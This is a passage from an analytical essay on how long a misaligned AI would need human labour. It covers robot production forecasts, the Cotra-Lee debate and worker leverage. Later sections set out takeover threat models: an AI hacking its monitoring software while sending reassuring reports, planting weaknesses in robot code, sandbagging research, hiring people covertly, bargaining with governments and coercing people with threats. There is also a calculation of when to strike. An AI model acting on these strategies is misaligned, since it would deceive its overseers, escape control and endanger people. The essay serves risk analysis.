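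The doubling time could also fall, because manufacturers learn to make things more cheaply as they make more of them. The forecaster then has to add up the time each doubling takes. Suppose the first doubling takes a year and the doubling time halves after every two doublings. Sixteenfold growth, which is four doublings, then takes 1 + 1 + ½ + ½ = 3 years.

| Growth needed | Doublings | 8 years each | 6 years each | 2 years each | 1 year each | 1 year at first, pace doubling after every two |
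|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 times | 4 | 32 years | 24 years | 8 years | 4 years | 3 years |
| 64 times | 6 | 48 years | 36 years | 12 years | 6 years | 3.5 years |
| 1,024 times | 10 | 80 years | 60 years | 20 years | 10 years | 3.9 years |

The last column barely rises because each pair of doublings takes half as long as the pair before, so the total never reaches four years. In general, if the pace doubles after every *k* doublings, the total stays below 2*kD*. How realistic this is depends on how fast costs fall. Davidson and Hadshar found no trustworthy data for robots, so they looked at other industries. In the economy as a whole, production has to double about three times before costs halve. In chemicals, it takes between one and ten doublings. Computer chips are an exception, at about a fifth of a doubling. Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double between one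 and five times before the pace of growth doubles.

This makes only a modest difference over a few doublings. If the first doubling takes one year, sixteenfold growth would take a little under two years at the fast end of the range and four years at the slow end. Assuming that the first doubling takes one year when it actually takes six would cause a much larger error.

Errors about how many machines the AI needs matter less. If the true number is four times the forecaster's estimate, that adds only two doublings.

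### Robots in 2026

Few of the five million industrial robots could leave their places to repair a pump. The remaining jobs need machines that can move around and use equipment designed for people, and humanoids are the most direct attempt to build such machines. Sales of full-size humanoids for commercial and professional use reached about 7,000 in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). Wider definitions give higher totals. TechNode's *China's AgiBot leads global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, Omdia says* (2026) gives about 13,000, and Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* gives 16,000.

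Sales then rose quickly. Manufacturers shipped more than 22,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026). Another count, reported in GDN Online (2026), is 19,100. Counterpoint counted another 16,000 shipments in the third quarter, bringing its nine-month total to more than 38,000, as the Chinese technology site ITHome reported in *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026).

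Counterpoint expected more than 50,000 humanoid robots for the whole year, about three times its figure for 2025. Forecasts for 2030 range from about half a million, in IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026), to 1.2 million, a Bank of America forecast reported in The Business Times' *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* (2026). Bank of America expects sales of 90,000 in 2026, so its forecast implies that annual sales will double about once a year.

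Counterpoint's figures add up to about 54,000 humanoids shipped since the start of 2025, which allows a rough estimate. Suppose that keeping AI going takes the work of 20 million people, at the low end of the tens of millions that Cotra guessed. A robot working around the clock could work as many hours as about four people, so the AI would need 5 million robots. That is about 90 times as many as have shipped, or six and a half doublings. Reaching that number would take six and a half years if the total doubled every year, and thirteen if it doubled every two years.

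This calculation assumes that every humanoid can do a person's job, and in 2026 they are nowhere near that. Of the humanoids that Counterpoint Research counted in the first half of the year, more than 60 per cent went into entertainment, research or producing training data. Manufacturing took 13 per cent and warehouses 5 per cent, or about 4,000 robots in total, and even those are mostly on trial. Susanne Bieller, secretary general of the International Federation of Robotics, told Reuters that carmakers were testing humanoids in single or double digits per plant, as The Business Times reported. The federation adds that many humanoids still need a person to operate them remotely, and that high maintenance costs and a weak business case are holding back sales to industry.

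Price is no longer the main obstacle, at least for the simpler models. AgiBot, the largest maker, shipped 9,700 robots in the first half of 2026 and had revenue of about $294 million, according to City News Service's *Shanghai's AgiBot Claims Over 43 Percent Global Market Share* (2026). If all of that came from selling robots, the average price was about $30,000. The Russian newspaper Kommersant, in *IFR* (2026), cites a much higher estimate from April 2025 that a humanoid cost hundreds of thousands of dollars to produce, and in some cases millions. The figures probably describe very different machines. At $30,000, Davidson and Hadshar's robot would pay for itself in about six weeks, but only if it could do $240,000 worth of work a year, which a robot that greets theme park visitors cannot do.

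There is little evidence on reliability. Kommersant describes a robot at the battery maker CATL that fits connectors with an accuracy above 99 per cent and has fully replaced manual work on that step. The American company Figure AI reported that several of its robots sorted parcels for about 200 hours without an operator stepping in. Each result covers a single repetitive task. Two hundred hours is a little over eight days, while a robot that has to pay for itself in five months must run for about 3,600 hours. Shops are a harder test, because the products change often and the robots have to work at all hours. ITHome says these conditions expose faults that laboratory tests miss.

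### Why Cotra and Lee disagree

Cotra and Lee looked at much the same evidence in 2026, but her median estimate for self-sufficient AI is about ten years and his is fifty. Lee also gives a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never happens. Cotra says it could well happen sooner than her median. Lee says twenty years is the earliest that sounds plausible to him, and he gives less than a 10 per cent chance that it happens by then. Neither calculated these numbers from a model. Lee bases his on an intuition he formed while writing about self-driving cars and delivery robots. Cotra bases hers on her expectation that companies will automate physical work and software at the same time while AI becomes much more intelligent.

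Lee and Davidson and Hadshar disagree much less about how fast robots could multiply. Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to go from the first prototype with all the abilities of a human body to between 100 million and a billion affordable, easily repaired robots. Going from 10,000 robots to 100 million takes about thirteen doublings, so even if these took up the whole period, each would take between nine and eighteen months. That is close to Davidson and Hadshar's estimate. Most of Lee's fifty years must therefore be the wait for the prototype.

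One reason he expects a long wait is that the human hand is full of touch sensors and can make very precise movements. Robots dance well because dancing is mostly a problem in physics. Picking something up without crushing it is harder, because the robot has to apply exactly the right force. Clara Collier, the debate's moderator, added the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that engineers may not have sensors that can record what a skilled hand feels, and that without those recordings they cannot train a robot to do the same. She had also heard the reply that robot hands might combine pressure sensors with infrared, much as self-driving cars add radar and laser sensors to make up for cameras that see less well than human eyes.

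AgiLink, a company spun off from AgiBot, is selling what it presents as the first robot hand with touch sensing over its whole surface, and has made more than 15,000 hands of various kinds, according to City News Service. If the new hand works as claimed, it weakens Brooks's objection, but whether robots can learn to use what the sensors record is still unknown.

Cotra suspects that today's humanoids are held back more by their software than by their bodies, as she thinks self-driving cars were. This matters for the forecast because better software could be installed on every robot already in use, so companies could keep building robots while the software improved. Better hands would require replacing the old hands or the whole robot, and most of the growth in numbers could start only after someone had designed them. On the rough calculation above, with the number of robots doubling every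 year, Cotra's ten years would leave about three and a half years for designing the new body.

Even a robot with good hands and a good mind would be of little use if a motor in its elbow wore out every week. Lee describes a prototype that costs perhaps a million dollars, runs for an hour or two on its battery and needs repair after a few days. He uses Starship, which makes small wheeled robots that deliver lunch at walking pace, to show how long such problems can take to solve. When he saw the robots at a university six years before the debate, they worked well and seemed about to spread everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but that still hasn't happened. Lee thinks the reasons are probably the engineering needed to make the robots more reliable, the human labour needed to maintain them, and thin profits.

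His last reason is that a small part of each job still needs a person. For most tasks, a simple machine fixed to the floor is cheaper and sturdier than a humanoid and can do at least 90 per cent of the work, as long as a person puts the box of parts next to it. Companies may therefore automate 95 to 99 per cent of each job, hire people for the rest, and expand the system. If machines do 99 per cent of the work and output grows a hundredfold, the system needs as many people as it did before automation. So the number of robots could double many times without shortening the period of dependence.

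Toyota's plans fit this pattern. La Opinión's *Toyota planea sumar 400,000 robots a sus fábricas desde 2028* (2026), citing Reuters, says the company may need about 400,000 robots from 2028. Most would be conventional industrial equipment. Toyota wants them for repetitive, heavy or hard-to-fill jobs and intends to keep employees for work that requires other abilities. It has not approved a budget for the robots.

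Cotra's answer, as for the small suppliers, is general-purpose robots. Lee concedes that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could still do most jobs if people redesigned the equipment, for instance by giving machines bigger knobs. An AI that controlled much of industry could order such redesigns on a large scale, so the robots would not have to match a human hand in every respect.

Ten years is enough time to build the robots only if software is the main obstacle or somebody designs a durable body very soon. The trials of 2026 showed little sign of such a body. A median of fifty years implies that a good prototype will probably take thirty years or more, even though AI systems will be helping with the design for most of that time and robot makers already have tens of thousands of machines to learn from. A better estimate is hard to make, but a reader who finds both assumptions too strong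 might put the median between fifteen and thirty years. That range would also allow for the skill that workers have never written down. The estimate would be higher if governments limited what robots may do.

### Biological and microscopic machines

Cotra treats the other route to self-sufficiency, through tiny and perhaps partly biological machines, as a separate branch of her forecast. She finds it hard to show that this route is very unlikely, or to say what would count as progress towards it over the next few years.

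Small machines could copy themselves quickly. Davidson and Hadshar point out that small objects have more surface area for their volume, so they can take in materials faster for their weight. Some bacteria can double their numbers in hours, fruit flies in days, and rats in about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar conclude from these examples that self-copying machinery might eventually double in days or weeks. They expect industry to reach this stage last, after factories run entirely by robots, but they allow that AI could develop the technology sooner.

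None of these organisms could keep a data centre running. Bacteria may be too simple to build complicated machines, and Davidson and Hadshar note that fruit flies may not be able to follow arbitrary instructions from an AI, because there is no code for programming a fly's brain as there is for a computer chip. A useful device would have to copy itself and also build other things to order, including chips or a replacement for them, and nobody has made one.

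The duration formula is of little use here. A device that doubled every day could multiply a billionfold in a month, so almost all of the time would go into inventing it, and there is no trend from which to predict such an invention. The AI would probably need people to do the laboratory work, so it would depend on at least a few of them until the device worked.

A forecaster should therefore give this route its own probability and combine it with the one for robots. Someone who gave robots a 30 per cent chance of making AI self-sufficient within ten years, and small machines a 10 per cent chance, would get a 37 per cent chance that at least one does so, if the two were independent. They probably aren't fully independent, since a very capable AI would speed up both. The small-machine route adds most to the chance of a very short period of dependence, because a single discovery could end it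 and robot sales would give little warning.

### What would change the estimate

Cotra and Lee largely agree on what to watch. Lee would look at the number of humanoids, what they can do, and especially what they cost to buy and repair. Cotra wants graphs of how fast robot hands are improving and how many humanoids companies make, in addition to her map of AI's supply chain. The table lists these signs and a few others that follow from the calculations above.

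| What to watch | Would shorten the estimate | Would lengthen it |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids in ordinary jobs | Factories and warehouses buy them in large numbers and then order more | Most sales still go to entertainment and research |
| Durability | Robots run for years, and other robots can repair them | Motors and hands fail after weeks, and people have to fix them |
| Hands | Robots handle fragile or awkward objects as well as people do | Even a hand that costs millions falls well short of a human one |
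| Control software | One system copes with unfamiliar tasks in unfamiliar places | Robots still need remote operators, and progress stalls |
| People needed for AI's supply chain | The number falls while output grows | The number stays level or rises with output |
| Stock of industrial robots | The doubling time drops well below eight years | It stays where it is |
| Small self-copying machines | A laboratory shows one that also builds things to order | Years of AI-led research produce nothing of the kind |

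Lee said that a rapid rise in the number of humanoids would be a sign that he was wrong, even if the robots were not very good. Shipments in 2026 look like the start of such a rise. He said he would next expect companies to put humanoids straight into human jobs, replacing a growing share of the workforce. From that point, he thinks robots could take over the remaining jobs in a decade or so. A few thousand humanoids on trial in factories and warehouses are too few to show that this replacement has begun.

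## Recognising how an AI would get people to work for it

Until there are enough capable robots, a misaligned AI has to get people to do its physical work. Carl Shulman, who studies the risks of advanced AI, explained how it might do so in *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, a 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast. In his account, people might do the work because they don't know anything is wrong, because someone they have never met is paying them, because their government or employer has made a deal with the AI, or because they are afraid of it.

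The table compares the four. Shulman explains how each would work, but most of the entries on what workers would believe and what an observer would see are inferences from his account.

| Form | What the AI needs | What the workers believe | What an observer would see | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concealment | Control of the software that monitors it, and time | They have ordinary jobs building data centres, factories and robots | Good safety reports and fast economic growth | People discover the AI's aims, or it has enough robots to stop obeying |
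| Hiring through intermediaries | Money, and a few people willing to act for it | They work for a human client | Odd payments, shell companies and jobs with no clear purpose | Banks or police trace the money, or the AI finds a stronger backer |
| Bargain with a government or company | A partner with land, electricity and workers | They work for their country or firm, which has a useful AI partner | A country or firm that had fallen behind suddenly catches up | The partner backs out, a rival stops the project, or the AI no longer needs the partner |
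| Rule by threat | A threat that people believe, and ways to watch them | The AI will harm them if they refuse | Open demands, and officials who obey them | People remove the threat or call the AI's bluff, or robots replace the workers |

### Concealment

In Shulman's central scenario, AI systems trying to take over start by hacking the servers they run on. People use software to train, inspect and restrict AI systems. Once the AI systems control that software, they can ignore the restrictions while sending people reassuring reports. Companies keep supplying chips and electricity, and ask the AI systems to help design factories and robots. The AI systems also write the robots' software, leaving weaknesses they can exploit later.

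The AI has a practical reason not to escape. There are a limited number of giant data centres, and people know where they are. If the AI stays in one and behaves well, people will maintain and enlarge the data centre without the AI having to pay them. Shulman says that by the end of this process, the takeover might consist of a largely automated army disobeying an order.

People would have to build a great deal of robotic industry before that could happen, and Shulman thinks rivalry between states could make them do it. A country one or two years ahead of its rivals can delay a dangerous build-up without falling behind. When the rivals catch up, its leaders may decide that falling behind is more dangerous than the build-up. Even if they never built an army, an AI that ran all the factories could use those factories for its own purposes.

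Workers and observers would find this form hard to recognise, because they would see much the same things if the AI were trustworthy. Shulman therefore thinks the software controls are the critical thing to watch, which people could lose long before anything went wrong in the physical world.

Hiding a plot is hard for the AI too, at least until it controls the servers. Until then, it has to do well at every task that people check, which might include writing a convincing plan for putting down a robot rebellion. Researchers can also reward it for producing evidence of its own plotting, a pressure no human conspirators have faced. Shulman put the chance of a forcible takeover at one in four or one in five.

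### Hiring through intermediaries

An AI with no official budget could still hire people. Shulman points out that the North Korean government raises revenue by stealing around the world, and that a capable AI could do the same. It could then pay people it contacted online, or criminals, without telling them who they were working for. Patel objects that somebody has to open a bank account in person and that payments are slow and heavily regulated. These obstacles would slow the AI down, but a few willing helpers could open accounts for it, and sites such as RentAHuman already let AI agents pay people for errands.

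An AI could not support a whole economy with stolen money. Shulman says that tens of billions of dollars would not build a nation-sized army. An American manual labourer earns about $40,000 a year, so $50 billion would employ 1.25 million people for one year, whereas Cotra guesses that AI depends on tens of millions. But most of those people already have employers who pay them for ordinary reasons. The AI would need to hire people secretly only for work that nobody would approve if they knew its purpose, such as setting up a data centre that it could use unobserved.

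Patel suggested that an AI might pose as a criminal gang that wanted its own data centre because no cloud company would rent it servers. Helpers who thought they were breaking the law for a gang would have their own reasons to keep quiet. An investigator who found payments to them might take these for ordinary crime and look no further.

### A bargain with a government or company

An AI that had copied itself off its developer's servers could offer its services to a government. Shulman expects countries that have fallen behind in AI to be the most willing to deal. If the United States and its allies were ahead, the AI could approach North Korea, Russia or China and offer advanced technology in return for workers and sites where it could build robots and data centres under its own control. It could hand over something useful straight away, and point out that if this government refused, another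 government or organisation might accept. A company losing to its competitors might also be tempted.

Patel found it hard to believe that any government would be so foolish. Shulman replied that the AI would have plenty of arguments. It could say that it had nothing against people and that treating its partners well afterwards would require very little of it. This might be true, but the government could not check. Holding the AI to such a promise is a separate problem.

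Shulman compares an AI recruiting human allies to the Spanish conquest of Mexico. The Spaniards were so outnumbered that they would have died fighting alone. They won over groups that resented Aztec rule, and those groups made up the overwhelming majority of the force that overthrew the empire. The Spaniards gradually subjugated these allies too. Shulman adds that an AI would need fewer allies if it could make each of them much stronger. Such an ally might quickly become too dangerous for other countries to attack. A bargain would probably be easier to spot than concealment, since large data centres are hard to hide, but people might have little time to act on the discovery.

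### Rule by threat

An AI could also coerce people if it acquired weapons capable of killing most of them. A government that tried to shut down its servers would then be risking its own citizens' lives. Patel thought a government should accept even that risk rather than lose all power to the AI. Shulman answered that leaders would be choosing between certain death now and a betrayal that might never come. The AI might ask only that nobody interfere while it built industry that could run without people. It could also threaten to kill individual leaders who refused.

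Patel points out that poorly equipped fighters beat the United States in Vietnam and Afghanistan. Shulman thinks American forces could destroy any fixed position in both wars, but legal, ethical and reputational limits kept them from suppressing resistance person by person. A hostile AI might have no such limits, and it could watch nearly everyone through the cameras and microphones in billions of phones. He concludes that an insurgency could not undo a takeover, and that people would have to prevent the takeover much earlier.

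But an AI that needed workers would harm itself by carrying out a threat to kill everyone. Shulman acknowledges that mass death would leave fewer people to build robots. He thinks some AI systems might accept this, because training constantly creates and deletes copies of them, and they may not care whether a particular copy survives. But some copies would have to survive, together with machinery that could rebuild industry, and with today's technology that machinery would have to be very large. Until the AI had it, carrying out the threat would be the suicide that Heninger describes, and people who understood this might refuse to comply. An AI that still needed workers would probably rely on threats against one official or one town instead, because it could carry those out without losing its workforce.

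An AI could combine these methods or switch between them. If a country discovered its secret plot, the AI might turn to threats or offer a bargain to one of that country's rivals.

### Acting early or waiting

If an AI can stay hidden, it gains a lot by waiting, because people will build the robots and factories for it. Shulman gives three reasons it might act sooner. Different AI systems may compete over when the takeover happens. Some may expect a newer generation of AI to replace them. People may also discover the plot while the AI waits.

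Suppose an AI has a 60 per cent chance of success if it acts today, and a 95 per cent chance if it waits two years for more robots without being discovered or replaced. It should wait only if its chance of avoiding both is above 0.60 ÷ 0.95, or about 63 per cent. If it thinks the risk of discovery or replacement is 40 per cent, it does better to act now.

Better methods of catching a misaligned AI could therefore provoke it into acting early. This is not necessarily bad for people, because an AI that acts early depends on more workers. Shulman also thinks an AI is most vulnerable in the earliest phase, when it needs large data centres that people can find. He expects its reliance on global supply chains to offer people little protection if it stays concealed, because the workers in those chains would keep supplying it. He sees more value in governments using the supply chain to regulate AI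 beforehand.

### A robot economy with dates

AI 2027, a 2025 scenario by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, follows an AI's concealment from beginning to end. It has two endings. In the one its authors found more plausible, a misaligned AI takes over after people have helped it build a robot economy.

In the scenario AI 2027, researchers at a fictional American company, OpenBrain, have evidence by October 2027 that their best system, Agent-4, is working against them. A committee of company and government representatives votes 6 to 4 to keep using it, because a Chinese competitor is only two months behind. Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, that secretly serves Agent-4. By December, senior officials are relying on Agent-5 for advice. It could attempt a coup, but people could probably still switch it off, so it lobbies and trades favours instead. AI 2027 says the story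 would still make sense if Agent-5 were no more persuasive than a typical corporate lobbyist.

In 2028, OpenBrain releases Agent-5 to the public, and many people lose their jobs. Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart each persuade their own country to speed up a military build-up. Both countries create special economic zones with few regulations, where the AIs plan production. Investors put in trillions of dollars, and people who have lost their jobs move there for very high pay. Agent-5 directs them through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses. Most of the new factories make more factories and machines. By the end of the year, the zones are producing a million robots a month.

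The zones depend heavily on the human economy at first. In their notes to the scenario, Kokotajlo and Lifland explain that the robot economy would start by using metal from human mines and taking over existing equipment. Alone, the zones would take about a year to double in size, and this trade lets them grow faster. By the time they outgrow the human mines, the AI has found new ones. By late 2029, people are obsolete except in a few niches, such as collecting old equipment to sell for scrap, though many leaders and managers carry on with jobs that no longer matter. The AI waits until mid-2030 and then kills almost everyone.

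All three of Shulman's reasons for acting early appear in the story, but none of them forces the AI to do so. Agent-4 avoids replacement by an unfriendly successor because it designs the successor itself. Researchers catch it plotting, but the committee lets it continue. The American and Chinese systems settle their rivalry by merging into a joint successor, which both governments mistake for a peace agreement. After that, the AI has little reason to hurry. Kokotajlo and Lifland write that Agent-5 cares much more about reliability than speed, since it would lose very little by starting to colonise space a few years later, while a failed attack could stop it for good. In *50* (2026), an episode of the AI risk podcast AXRP, Lifland says that the AI systems first make sure they could survive on their own "with extremely high probability". If two committee members had voted the other way, Agent-4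 might have had to act while it still needed people for almost everything.

According to AI 2027, December 2027 is probably the last month in which people have any plausible chance of keeping control. The AI still needs large numbers of them to build factories throughout 2028, so it depends on human workers for about a year after that chance has probably gone.

A million robots a month is far above present production. Counterpoint Research counted 16,000 humanoids in the third quarter of 2026, or about 5,300 a month. Monthly output would have to double between seven and eight times, or about once every four months, to reach a million by the end of 2028. Shipments in the first half of 2026 were nearly four times those of a year earlier, so they were doubling about every six months. At that pace, output would reach a million a month in the first half of 2030. But the scenario includes robots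 of all kinds. The International Federation of Robotics expects factories to install about 55,000 industrial robots a month in 2026, and if those are added, output would have to double only about every seven months.

One forecast is that superintelligent managers would beat ordinary trends by converting existing factories, as car makers did when they switched to building aircraft in the Second World War, but about five times as fast. They would still face physical limits. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) examines two of these, the time it takes to build factories and the supply of components.

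The authors have also revised their dates. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, had moved his median for the rapid growth in AI abilities from 2027 to 2028 before the scenario was published, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. The group kept 2027 partly because he still thought it was the most likely single year. His later forecasts concern an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he moved his median for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

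*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) finds that AI has been progressing at roughly 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's pace. If it continues at 75 per cent, the automated coder will arrive in mid-2027, and at 60 per cent, in early 2028. The group's forecasts assume that progress is as fast as technically possible, with no government slowing it down. The update does not apply the 75 per cent pace to the rest of the scenario, but doing so would put production of a million robots a month in early 2030 and the takeover in early 2032. Robot production could reach that level later still, because the 75 per cent figure mostly measures progress in AI.

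Lifland says in the AXRP interview that the authors tried to get the most important points right and filled in many details they knew were unlikely. The exact months therefore deserve less weight than the order of events, in which people first lose control, then become unnecessary, and then die.

### People who follow an AI's instructions

Workers in the zones do AI-directed labour, which is physical work in which people follow detailed instructions from an AI. A worker repairing a machine might wear a camera and an earpiece. The AI sees the machine through the camera, says which bolt to loosen, checks the result and gives the next instruction. Some warehouses already use a much simpler version, in which workers hear through a headset which item to fetch next.

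Davidson and Hadshar expect AI-directed labour to be the first stage of very fast industrial growth, because it requires better AI but no better robots. Besides advising each worker, an AI could use the recordings to improve whole factories, and it could coordinate large projects by tracking everyone involved and changing the plan as they worked. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this would raise physical output about tenfold. They get there by multiplying three factors:

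- Workers would produce about twice as much each. Within a firm, the best workers now produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average one.
- Better organisation would triple output, because the top firms are about three times as productive as the average firm.
- The number of manual workers would double, as people whose office jobs AI had taken moved into physical work.

The product is 2 × 3 × 2 = 12, which they round to about 10.

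The estimate is probably too high. Top firms are productive partly because they employ good workers and own good machines, so the first two factors include some of the same gain. Doubling the workforce would not double output unless the new workers also had tools and materials. If better organisation were worth a factor of 2 and the extra workers a factor of 1.5, output would rise sixfold. Some industries would gain much less. For example, a power station already running at full capacity would not produce more electricity if its technicians worked faster.

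Even so, AI-directed labour could greatly speed up the production of robots. If factories made ten times the 655,000 industrial robots they expect to install in 2026, they would make a little over half as many as the zones in AI 2027. People would then be helping to end the AI's need for their work several years sooner.

It would also make individual workers easier to replace. An AI that can talk a newcomer through a repair still needs somebody on the spot, but no longer an experienced technician. Each time an experienced worker wore the camera, the AI would record a little more of the tacit knowledge that made that worker valuable.

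In Cotra and Lee's debate, Lee hoped people would refuse to live in a society run this way. Refusing would be easier if they had other ways to earn a living, but in AI 2027 they do not, because AI has taken their old jobs. People in that position would be deciding whether to take a well-paid job following instructions through an earpiece, rather than whether to live under an AI's rule.

### Whether an AI would treat its workers well

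Some people find an AI's dependence on human workers reassuring, because the AI has to keep them alive and able to work. Others reply that rulers who needed cheap labour have often enslaved people to get it.

The reply is right that being needed does not make people free. Patel suggested to Shulman that conquerors have often had a reason to spare a territory's people because those people accounted for much of its value. Many of the people they spared later did forced labour.

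A shortage of workers can improve their treatment or worsen it. After the Black Death, labour was scarce in much of Europe. English labourers could move to employers who paid more, and wages eventually rose despite laws meant to hold them down. In much of eastern Europe, landlords later tied peasants to the land. Historians disagree about the causes, but scarcity helped workers more where they could leave.

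An AI would find it easier to force people to work if they had nowhere else to go. If there were several independent governments, people could flee from one that the AI controlled, and the others might attack its data centres. Some people conclude that an AI planning to use forced labour would first try to bring everyone under a single government. But one large country with closed borders might be enough, since it could supply millions of workers.

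Force also works better for jobs that are easy to check. An overseer can easily see whether a labourer has dug a ditch, but not whether a chip engineer has adjusted a machine as well as she could have. An AI that relied on the engineer's own knowledge would have a good reason to reward her. AI-directed labour weakens that reason, because the AI knows what each step should look like and can check it through the camera.

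Even if an AI treated people well, it might do so only for those it needed. Cotra guesses that it would need tens of millions, which is about 1 per cent of the world's population or less. Those workers would need others to feed and look after them, but most people might still be outside the group. The AI would have little reason to care for people outside it unless harming them would disrupt the work.

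### When nobody knows who is replaceable

As robots take over more tasks, AI may reach the point Cotra foresees, where nobody can tell whether it still depends on the remaining workers. A technician might still work at a highly automated electrical substation because no robot can do her job, because a robot would cost more, because the law requires a person on site, or because nobody has got round to replacing her. These cases would look the same to an observer, but the AI would be in serious trouble without her only if no robot could do the job, since it could pay the difference if a robot just cost more.

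Running the substation without its human worker would test whether it still needs her, but the owner would have little reason to take the risk. A short trial would not be conclusive, because a site that runs for a week without people may still break down in the sixth month. One proposed warning sign that AI can do without human workers is a sealed data centre whose machines repair everything inside it and need only discarded electronics from outside. That would be much stronger evidence than a factory with very few staff, though a data centre that made its own spare parts would still need electricity.

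A misaligned AI might also mislead the testers. In AI 2027, Agent-4 deliberately does poor work on research that would lead to its replacement. An AI that wanted people to feel necessary could do the same with robot repair by letting robots fail at tasks they could already do.

The AI would also be unsure of skills it hasn't tested, as Heninger argued. In the scenario, the AI deals with this uncertainty by waiting and gathering more power. Every week without an attack makes people trust it more, even though it is using that time to make an attack safer for itself.

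People could also lose their leverage before machines can match them. Cotra says that once AI needs only thousands or hundreds of people, a small number of willing defectors or coerced workers becomes a serious concern. Lee points out that an AI needing only a thousand humanoid bodies could use robots that broke down every week and keep repairing or replacing them. But he doubts that AI will need so few people before robots can do nearly everything.

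Asking how long the AI would take to replace a group of workers may therefore be more useful than asking whether it could. An AI that needed a year to replace the crews who repair its power lines would depend on them for that year, even if it already had a design for the robots that would do their jobs.

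## Working out whose refusal would matter

An AI can depend on people completely without depending on any particular person. If one member of a crew that repairs its power lines stopped work, the AI would hire somebody else, but it would be in serious trouble if all the crews stopped.

The people able to do a job have collective leverage if the AI would lose a lot from all of them refusing. A worker has individual leverage only if the AI would lose a lot from her refusing alone. The argument that people are safe while an AI needs their work relies on collective leverage, but each person decides individually whether to refuse and faces the consequences of her own decision.

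### How many people would have to refuse

If *N* people can do a job and the AI needs *M* of them, it runs short only when more than *N* − *M* refuse. Suppose it needs 10 million people, anyone will do, and there are 8 billion to choose from. It needs 0.125 per cent of them, so more than 99.875 per cent would have to refuse. If it needs only 1,000, one willing person in eight million is enough. (Many of the 8 billion are too young, old or ill to work, but halving the pool only raises the first figure to 0.25 per cent.)

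An AI that needed 10 million workers would run short only if more than 99.875 per cent of people refused, and it is hard to think of anything that so many people have ever agreed on. Still, the number of workers an AI needs makes a large difference. If 99.9 per cent of people refused, the remaining 8 million would be 2 million too few for that AI, but an AI that needed only 1,000 workers would have 8,000 willing people for each job.

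An AI that needs ten million workers has to win over, deceive or conquer as many people as live in some countries, while one that needs a thousand has to control only as many as fit in a large office building. Cotra wants to track whether the number is a million or a thousand, and she worries about defectors and coerced workers once it falls that low. In her debate with Lee, she says she expects such milestones to matter more for policy than full self-sufficiency, which she thinks will come late.

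Small groups matter much more when few people can do the job. The numbers in this table are invented to show by how much.

| Work | People who can do it | People the AI needs | Share who must refuse before the AI runs short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting and carrying | 8 billion | 10 million | More than 99.875% |
| Lifting and carrying, after most of it is automated | 8 billion | 1,000 | More than 99.99998% |
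| Electrical repair | 10 million | 1 million | More than 90% |
| Adjusting one kind of chip-making machine | 2,000 | 1,500 | More than 25% |
| Keeping a remote mine open this week | 60 | 50 | More than 16.7% |

On these figures, 501 machine technicians could leave the AI short of workers, and so could 11 people at the mine.

The technicians are scarce because few people have their skills, and the miners are scarce because few other miners live nearby. Miners in Australia can't replace the workers at Lee's mine in Chile until they get there, but an AI with money could fly them in within days. Training a chip technician can take years, so people with a rare skill usually keep their leverage longer than people who are scarce because of their location. The miners' leverage would last longer if the government closed the border or the neighbours blocked the road.

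The AI's stocks matter as well. Suppose the AI loses *v* for each day it goes without the work after its stocks run out, the stocks last *s* days, and finding and training replacements takes *r* days. A refusal then costs it

*L* = *v* × (*r* − *s*)

or nothing at all if the stocks outlast the search. If a line crew takes 30 days to replace and backup power lasts 3, the AI loses 27 days of electricity. If chip engineers take three years to replace and the AI has enough chips for seven, it loses nothing, provided it is content not to grow. An AI that wants to grow as fast as possible has almost no spare chips, so the same engineers could hurt it from the first month.

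A refusal is also easier for the AI to break when it depends on only a few workers. If eleven miners can close a mine by refusing to work, the AI has only eleven people to bribe or threaten. If five engineers know how to fix a particular fault, the AI needs only one of them to cooperate. If each engineer has an 80 per cent chance of holding out, and they decide independently, the chance that all five hold out is 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or about 33 per cent.

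### Evidence from RentAHuman

RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, offers a small test of how many people would take work from an AI. People list their skills, location and hourly rate. An AI agent, software that carries out tasks with little supervision, can search the profiles, post a job, choose a worker and release the payment. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* said at the time that the site was probably a gimmick, but soon after the launch its counters showed more than 160,000 people for hire and 81 AI agents posting jobs, according to Financial Express' *Beyond the bot*.

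In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) report what they describe as the first measurement of such a market. On 20 February they downloaded all the public listings they could get, which came to 303. Each account's identifier shows how the account connects to the site, and 99 of the listings came through channels built for software. The median listing had 29 applications, and the median pay was $25 per worker. By then, the platform claimed 539,000 registered workers.

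The paper's figure for how many jobs found a worker needs correcting. Mehta and Deshkumar write that 295 of the 303 listings, or 97.4 per cent, were at least partly filled. But they also attribute 194 of those 295 to just nine listings, so the 295 must be individual worker places. A single listing can offer hundreds of places, and the 303 listings offered 12,049 in total, of which 295 is 2.4 per cent. Elsewhere the paper gives 0.8 per cent. On either figure, more than 97 per cent of the places were unfilled.

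There were enough applicants to fill the empty places. The paper gives a total of 50,953 applications in one passage, but its breakdown by channel adds up to 29,953, so there were roughly 100 to 170 applications for every place filled. Some requesters also got work without hiring anyone. One of the researchers applied for a task following an Instagram page, followed it and sent proof, but the requester never accepted the application or paid.

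In a market like this, one person's refusal has no effect. Suppose a listing has one place and 29 applicants, and each applicant would have a 90 per cent chance of withdrawing if they learned that a misaligned AI had posted it. The chance that all 29 withdraw is 0.9<sup>29</sup>, or about 5 per cent. Even if each had a 99 per cent chance of withdrawing, the AI would still find a worker about one time in four.

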